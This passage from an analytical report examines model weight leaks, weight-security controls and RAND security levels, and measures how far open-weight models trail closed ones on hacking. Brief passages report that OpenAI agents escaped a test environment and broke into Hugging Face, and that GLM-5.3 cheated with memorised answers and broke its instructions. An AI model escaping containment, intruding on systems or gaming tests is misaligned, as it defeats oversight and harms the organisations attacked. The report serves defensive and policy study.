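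As with an open release, Meta had no practical way to reverse the leak. It could turn down new applicants or ask websites to remove the link, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. These reports contain no sign of a break-in at Meta, so somebody with an approved copy probably shared it.

### Miqu

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and users speculated that it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

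The leaked copy was quantised, which means it stored each parameter less precisely to make the file smaller. The Decoder reported that Miqu still equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most early tests, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Yet Mensch called it an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers.

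Mistral had also watermarked the file. A watermark can help a company identify whose copy leaked and may discourage future leaks, but it does not stop the file from working.

Mistral shared its model with far fewer recipients than Meta did, but an employee of one customer still leaked it. We can't estimate from these two cases how often limited releases leak, because we would also need to know how many did not leak, and companies have little reason to announce those.

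### Mythos

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos capable enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks and offered a preview only to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco. These partners could query the model, but Anthropic did not publish or share the weights.

*Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, from The Decoder, summarises a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. They used the access of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly built simple websites and did not attempt cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

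The group described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was using the model on machines it did not control, so Anthropic could end its access. For the threshold window, this is the most important difference from LLaMA and Miqu, even though the article uses the word "leaked".

Anthropic later disclosed what may be the same episode in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the document, says contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key in April to several models, including Mythos Preview. The model was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had accessed the weights.

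The 90 minutes are reassuring, but the two weeks are less so, because a user who finds a serious flaw in a widely used program during that time still knows about it after losing access. That period is also long enough to collect training data on a large scale, as the two-week campaign alleged against DeepSeek suggests.

### Code, documents and conversations

Companies have also lost secrets other than weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, but not the weights. The code could help outsiders write better scaffolds, but it would not give them the model. Days earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about Mythos.

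The most serious recent allegation concerns OpenAI. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The allegations are unproven and concern conversations and documents, not model weights.

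NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that foreign governments could learn about the company's technology fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working.

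Also in October, outside security testers gained access to Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service where much of the company's work takes place. In *AI #192*, the AI blogger thezvi called it the scariest hack of the week and wrote that the testers had got in through weaknesses at third parties. The testers were not hostile and did no major damage, but a spy with the same access could have learnt a good deal about how Anthropic builds its models.

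None of these incidents shows that anyone stole weights, but they make it harder to believe the companies' general security is very strong. They would also help rivals replicate a model even if its weights stayed safe.

### RAND's security levels

Security specialists usually describe the protection of weights on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker, defined by the people, time and money it can devote to a single operation. A developer reaches a level when its defences would probably stop that type of attacker and all weaker ones.

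| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
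| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is much larger than the budgets suggest, because a state can use resources that no criminal group has, such as intelligence services and legal protection at home. RAND warned that if AI quickly became more capable, adequate security would need much more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

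A developer's security level matters for preserving a period of bounded AI services because different attackers would use stolen weights differently. A criminal might sell or publish them, whereas a state would more likely use them in secret, so defenders would not know that the period had ended.

### What developers have reached

According to the security blog's summary, Anthropic designed the protections for its current models to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through a series of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets a standard that would stop those insiders and states.

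The August report lists ten controls. One requires two people to approve any access to the weights, so a dishonest employee cannot act alone. Another limits how fast data can leave the network. If a model takes up 1,500 gigabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second (both figures are illustrative), copying it out takes about 17 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Others allow only approved programs to run and reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations.

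These measures are sensible but hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the document but had not done so.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3. The claim comes from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it, but it fits Anthropic's own account. Level 3 includes insiders, and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, so "just below" seems about right.

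Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same story, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state threats, and said protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security that needs cooperation with government. OpenAI said security was among its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

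A 2025 report, described in Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither AI companies nor existing data centres could prevent a state from stealing weights. NDTV reports that in August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

Higher security levels would cost the companies money and also slow them down, because stricter access rules hinder the researchers who work with the weights. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company that fears losing its lead to a rival next month may rationally accept some risk that a spy will steal its weights next year, even if the public would rather it protected the weights.

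Better security would also leave distillation untouched, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out.

### Why more holders mean more risk

Suppose that each holder of a model's weights has a chance p of leaking them in a given month, and that the holders are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak that month is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5 per cent with five holders and about 39 per cent with 500. These numbers are invented, but they show why a release like LLaMA's was unlikely to stay limited for long.

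The formula underestimates the risk from a deliberate thief, who looks for the weakest holder instead of choosing one at random. Adding one careless partner can therefore raise the risk more than adding ten careful ones. Mistral's early-access customers were companies, but an employee of one of them leaked Miqu, so n is closer to the number of people who can copy the file than to the number of contracts.

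A partner that only queries a hosted model does not hold the weights. It adds to the risk of unauthorised use, as the Mythos case showed, but much less to the risk of a lasting copy. This is a strong reason to offer restricted releases through an interface.

A developer that gives its weights to no customer still has to store them wherever the model runs. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from several providers, some with better security than others. It also expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than defences improve.

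Anthropic's third reason for concern is the one that most complicates the case for restricted access. As a developer checks its customers' identities more strictly and blocks distillation, legitimate-looking ways of extracting a model's abilities become more expensive, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Keeping rivals away from the interface could therefore increase the leak rate unless weight security improves at the same time.

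### What an absence of known thefts can show

None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of a current frontier model's weights, but that does not show that no such theft has occurred.

The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI risks to national security. An insider had told Harris about a conversation in which a security official at an AI lab told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. This secondhand account is weak evidence about the lab, but the reasoning it describes is clearly bad. A state that had stolen a model would gain little by putting it on a public leaderboard, and doing so would warn the victim.

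Even a record with no thefts would be weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose that three companies each held a frontier model for two years and nobody stole any of them. If each company loses its weights at a constant rate λ per month, the chance of no thefts over the 72 company-months is e^(−72λ), which falls to 5 per cent only when λ reaches about 0.042. The record would therefore be compatible, at the usual statistical standard, with a rate just below that. For the three companies together, this is a rate of up to about 12 per cent a month, which is worse than the highest rate in the earlier table on leaks.

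If outsiders learn of only half of all thefts, the same clean public record is consistent with twice that rate. Nobody knows whether the true fraction is a half or a tenth.

The record is even weaker evidence about states. If the leading companies are near level 3, a capable state that has not stolen their weights may not have made it a priority yet. Its decision could depend on how valuable the next model looks, so a year without reported thefts, when models were weaker, would be little guide to the risk in a year when a company announces something decisive. Defenders should probably use the record to assess the risk from careless employees and opportunistic criminals, and rely on security assessments for states.

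### What a thief still needs

Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs a lot of hardware to use them well. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a rack of specialised servers, and running thousands of agents at once takes many such racks. Developers of closed models do not usually publish their models' sizes, but the strongest of these models are unlikely to be easy to run.

The thief also needs engineers. A weights file does not include the software that runs the model, and the company's design may differ from published ones. If the thief did not take the software too, engineers have to reconstruct it. Turning the model into an agent then takes the same work as with an open-weight model, and the engineers have to keep the servers running.

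The stolen copy also stops improving on the day of the theft, while the developer continues to train new models. If open-weight models trail by about six months, anyone can download something as good by the end of that period, and the thief loses its advantage over other outsiders. But in that time the thief may be able to do a lot of harm or improve its own models. The thief can also read the stolen model's hidden reasoning and full token probabilities, which makes the model a much better teacher for distillation than one behind an interface.

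These requirements mostly rule out amateurs and small criminal groups, which level 3 security should stop anyway. The states it does not stop tend to have their own data centres and engineers. The requirements also offer little protection if the thief publishes the file, because one skilled group can then write the missing software for everyone, and users need only rent the servers.

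## Agent tests: what downloadable models can do on their own

A downloaded or stolen model that answers test questions well may still fail partway through a long task. The threshold window closes only when outsiders have a working agent, which could be some time after an open-weight model matches a closed one on a benchmark. Most of the detailed public tests concern hacking, where a tester can easily check whether an attack succeeded.

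### A 32-step attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the open-weight models GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. AISI picked them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model when it came out.

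One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

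The other part used *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when new. The other ranges gave broadly similar results.

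AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The open-weight agents were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

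The study's simulated networks have no active defenders, few security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent that does well on them might still fail against a well-defended company. But AISI did not try to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. It considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything other than hacking.

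The lag was also measured at a skill level that closed models had already passed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps AISI had observed, and its study does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes charts in which two newer closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, nearly finish the range on which GLM-5.2 stalled. In July, nobody knew how long outsiders would take to reach step 32.

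### Do services spread faster than agents?

A narrow task is close to a bounded service, while the range requires an agent. If open-weight models trail by four months on narrow tasks and by seven on the range, outsiders would get each new generation of services about three months before they got comparable agents. Defenders would then have slightly more time to prepare for agents than the general benchmarks suggest.

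The three-month difference between the two tests is too small to rely on. AISI expresses an open-weight model's lag by naming the closed model it resembles. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so matching GLM-5.2 to one rather than the other changes its lag by about three months. V4 Pro's results point the same way as GLM-5.2's and strengthen the case somewhat, but two models on a handful of ranges are still not much evidence.

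It is also unclear why GLM-5.2 stalled. It may have been unable to keep to a plan over so many steps, which would be a weakness as an agent. Or the next step may have needed a hacking skill that it lacked. That would be a missing service, which an outsider could supply by calling another model for that step. AISI acknowledges that it cannot distinguish between these explanations with its data.

A second government assessment covers a wider range of work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores:

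| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
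| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on questions with a short answer but fell well behind on work that takes many steps. This is weaker evidence that services spread first than it seems, because two other differences between the tests could produce the same pattern. All four models score above 90 per cent on the mathematics and science questions, so a better model could not score much higher. PortBench, which tests work with many steps, is private, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests of any kind. On SWE-Bench Verified, which also requires many steps but is public, GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5.

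CAISI also combined its tests into a single estimate of each model's ability. Its method treats a model as having an ability θ and a task as having a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 per cent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The hacking lag agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. But this method cannot show whether a model is better at short tasks than at long ones, because it represents ability as a single number.

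CAISI switched off the developers' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, before testing the closed models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which gave them an advantage that members of the public don't get. An ordinary customer who tried to use the public version of Opus 4.8 for an attack would get less help than its score implies, and might already do better with GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability gives a reason to doubt that the seven-month lag is specific to agents. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can construct an *exploit*, a working attack on a particular flaw. That is a more bounded task than taking over a network. Yet Barry reported that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on this index, about the same as GLM-5.2 on AISI's range.

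Another test, by the testing company Vals, found a small gap between open-weight and closed models even on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. One of its two scenarios required an agent to break into one company to reach another. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, while Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that open-weight models are generally poor at long attacks, though an eight-point gap doesn't translate directly into months of lag.

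So services probably spread a little faster than agents, by weeks or a few months. That lead does not give outsiders a useful services-only period, because GLM-5.2 was already a capable agent when Z.ai published it. It could carry out a third of a 20-machine attack without help.

### Longer tasks

The *time horizon*, a method from the research organisation METR, measures agents more directly. Testers record how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and a larger share of shorter ones.

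This would be the ideal measure for comparing open-weight and closed agents, but there is little recent data. METR ran a preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. The forum user louismegatron noted in *louismegatron's Shortform* that METR's current results contained no Chinese models, and had to use an older set. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for any open-weight model from 2026.

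Lyptus Research, a group of safety researchers, applied the same method to hacking, with 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models of early 2026 had a horizon of roughly three hours and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. That lag is about one doubling, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

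Lyptus also found that the horizon depends heavily on how much computation the agent may use. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. That increase is a factor of about 3.4, or 1.76 doublings, which corresponds to ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling. If open-weight models gain as much from a larger budget, an outsider could make up more than the whole lag by paying for five times as many tokens.

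A larger budget would help the closed model too, so a standing lead might not change. But a threshold window would close sooner, because outsiders would reach a given level, such as a ten-hour attack, earlier. A lag measured with a small budget may therefore overstate how long defenders have. Low prices make the overstatement worse. One range run with Opus 4.5 cost $85, which would buy an outsider 71 runs with V4 Pro.

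louismegatron proposed that outsiders could simply try again. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for a leak among n holders. To match a stronger model that succeeds with probability q on a single attempt, the weaker model therefore needs

n = log(1 − q)/log(1 − p)

attempts. If p is 30 per cent and q is 50 per cent, n is just under two. louismegatron compared several Chinese models with American rivals of the same period, such as DeepSeek's updated R1 with OpenAI's o3, and concluded that two attempts were enough to reach a similar time horizon at a lower cost.

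The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. A model that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail again for the same reason, and AISI gave GLM-5.2 ten runs at a range on which it tended to stall. Retrying also requires some way to tell which attempt worked, which is easy for an exploit but harder for a business plan. In a real network, the first failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

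### What GLM-5.3 added

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks because of what the model could do. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both on ExploitBench, where the model must turn a flaw into a working attack. Although self-reported, these results fit the pattern in which the open-weight model is strongest on the more bounded task.

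noze's *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 starts from the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2, and that all of the gains came from post-training, the later stage in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning. Two months of further training produced a considerably better agent from a model of the same size. Other groups can also train downloaded weights further if they have the computing power and can build suitable practice tasks. An open-weight model's capability at release is therefore a lower limit on what outsiders may eventually get from it.

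Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and concluded that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presented this as the arrival of the models Anthropic had expected when it limited access to Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The article also reports that GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 per cent of 100 tasks in a harder internal test, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

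Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had some reason to emphasise how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. But it also had a reason to present its own model as far ahead, and the ExploitBench result shows the two nearly tied. The near tie may partly reflect the scoring. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, whereas CAISI gave credit for partial progress, and the size of the gap between two models can depend on which measure is used.

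In October, Epoch AI ran the most demanding public test of an open-weight agent. It gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation. The model had up to 48 hours for each one, and the fastest took 12.

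The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the expense. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment but excluding salaries. That is about $17,000 for each of the six successes. On RAND's scale of attackers, an amateur could afford one more attack once the system existed, but only a well-funded criminal group or a state could have afforded to develop it.

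GLM-5.3 also failed against Google Chrome, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on that attempt too. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. That result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because Anthropic counted patches, while Epoch AI counted browser versions, each containing several fixes.

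Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 is a less dependable agent than the Firefox result implies. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that in separate tests the model relied on code it had memorised and broke its instructions. Recalling an answer from training does not show that a model can find a new one. Breaking instructions is a serious fault in an agent that a company wants to run unattended, though it may matter less to a criminal who only cares whether the attack works.

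These are the main estimates of how far open-weight agents trail:

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | more than 7 months |
| Combined hacking ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
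| Time horizon for hacking (Lyptus, in The Decoder) | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| Index of hacking benchmarks (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### From weights to a working agent

In the formula for the window, d is the time an outsider needs to turn published weights into an agent. For an ordinary agent, d is probably a few days. Good scaffolds are free, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 needed little setup. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, ran it on rented servers, and used the standard agent that comes with Inspect, a freely available testing program. CAISI set up the model, ran all the tests and wrote its report within about a month of the model's release.

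Outsiders can also run an open-weight model in a scaffold that a closed developer built for its own model, and so benefit from that developer's engineering without having to repeat it. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3, running inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. The benchmark tests long software work rather than hacking.

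The company Hacktron, which sells automated security testing, ran a similar test with its own scaffold. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports how many of 15 recently repaired flaws in a small web application each of eight models could find again using that same scaffold. The agents had no internet access, and the repairs had appeared after the models' stated training dates, so the models should not have known the answers. The paper concludes that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly. Hacktron has a reason to welcome that result, because it wants to depend less on closed developers. Finding flaws in a small application is also easier than attacking a network.

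Neither test proves that a better scaffold narrows the gap, because a closed model benefits from it as well. A good scaffold should help the weaker model catch up on tasks that both can mostly do, but it may help the stronger one more on tasks at the limit of what either can do. For example, a scaffold might only recognise success and allow a second, independent attempt. If an open-weight model solves a task 60 per cent of the time and a closed one 80 per cent, this scaffold raises their success rates to 84 and 96 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. On a harder task, where they start at 10 and 20 per cent, their rates rise to 19 and 36 per cent, and the gap grows from 10 points to 17.

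Even so, both figures for the open-weight model went up. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen, argues that risk should be judged for the whole system, including the model, the scaffold, the tools and the degree of autonomy, and that testing a model alone materially understates the danger. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, but a smaller observation supports its argument. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without Z.ai's recommended instructions. If a few lines of text matter that much on short questions, the set-up could easily matter more on a long task.

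Safeguards add little to d, because users can often remove them from downloaded weights, and for some tasks there are none to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it, although it did refuse most openly malicious questions.

An agent for a difficult target takes longer. Epoch AI had its Firefox results about two months after Z.ai published the weights, and needed a six-figure budget. A less skilled criminal group might need longer, while a state could finish sooner by assigning more people. A reasonable range for d is therefore a few days to about two months.

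Most of the lags in the table already compare one working agent with another. An outsider who wants an agent as good as the ones AISI tested needs only a scaffold of similar quality, so the total delay on the range is not much more than seven months. For a target that requires special preparation, the delay might be nine months. Defenders who need six months for repairs would finish with one to three months to spare. But the lag on AISI's narrow tasks was only four months, so the same defenders would be late against a threat that depends mainly on those skills.

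People still do some of the work. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a working exploit from two known flaws in eight hours for $20.40, and needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At that rate, one person could supervise about 24 such agents in an eight-hour day, so the need for a human operator does little to limit the number of attacks.

### Agents in use

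In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. The case is relevant to restricted access because a model that anyone could download helped defend against a closed developer's system.

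SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Of these, 1,097 were rated medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. If the claim is accurate, open-weight models can do much of the repair work that defenders would otherwise need a closed model for, but attackers could use the same search to find targets.

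Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. The Next Web also cites Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls the argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. In terms of the window, Delangue's argument concerns how quickly defenders can find and block an attack, while Papadatos's concerns D, the time it takes to install a repair everywhere.

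Public evidence of harmful agents is harder to tie to particular models. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026, but does not identify the model. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October became known as "Black October". Lambert, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosure doesn't show whether the person who found the flaw used AI, or whether the AI was open-weight.

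In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security writer Sanabria (2026) doubted in September that attackers had made much use of AI's most advanced abilities. They clearly used AI to write better phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks. But Sanabria had seen little evidence that they routinely used it to discover new flaws, and suspected they didn't need to, because attacks on years-old flaws still work well enough. Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could carry out an entire attack, since they avoid extra work when they can.

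This may explain why open-weight agents that can build exploits in a laboratory have not yet visibly changed ordinary crime. The lack of visible change is only weak evidence that the agents are harmless, partly because their misuse is harder to identify. The developer of a closed model can publish what it finds in its records, as Anthropic did with an espionage campaign in 2025. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on private servers, investigators see only the traces left in the victim's network, which may look much the same whichever model the attacker used.

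## Restricted releases: what happened when access to frontier models was limited

A developer that fears attackers would misuse an agent can offer it only to chosen users. The attempts so far are rough natural experiments, since we can compare when a restriction began with when outsiders got something comparable. They are better evidence of how long a lead lasts than of how much harm it prevents, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done without the restriction.

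OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to restrict access with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 it announced the model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. But two recent graduates of Brown University had already trained a model of the same size and put it online in August, so OpenAI's lead lasted about six months. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

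GPT-2 was close to a bounded service, since it wrote a passage and stopped, but it was too weak to help defenders prepare. The models that companies restricted in 2026 were agents that could find a flaw in a program and build an attack on it without human help. These cases are useful for testing a threshold window or a standing lead, but not a services-only window, which was already over for these capabilities when the first partner received access.

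### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April 2026, that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company believed the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that others would soon have similar models. It wanted defenders to repair important software first.

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Some had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

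On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. In October it replaced the partner list with a programme of three access tiers that security teams can apply for. The programme includes the newer Mythos 5.1.

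Anthropic therefore loosened the restriction in stages but kept some form of vetting for advanced cyber work throughout. The known exception is the group that gained access through a contractor on the first day.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. An update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

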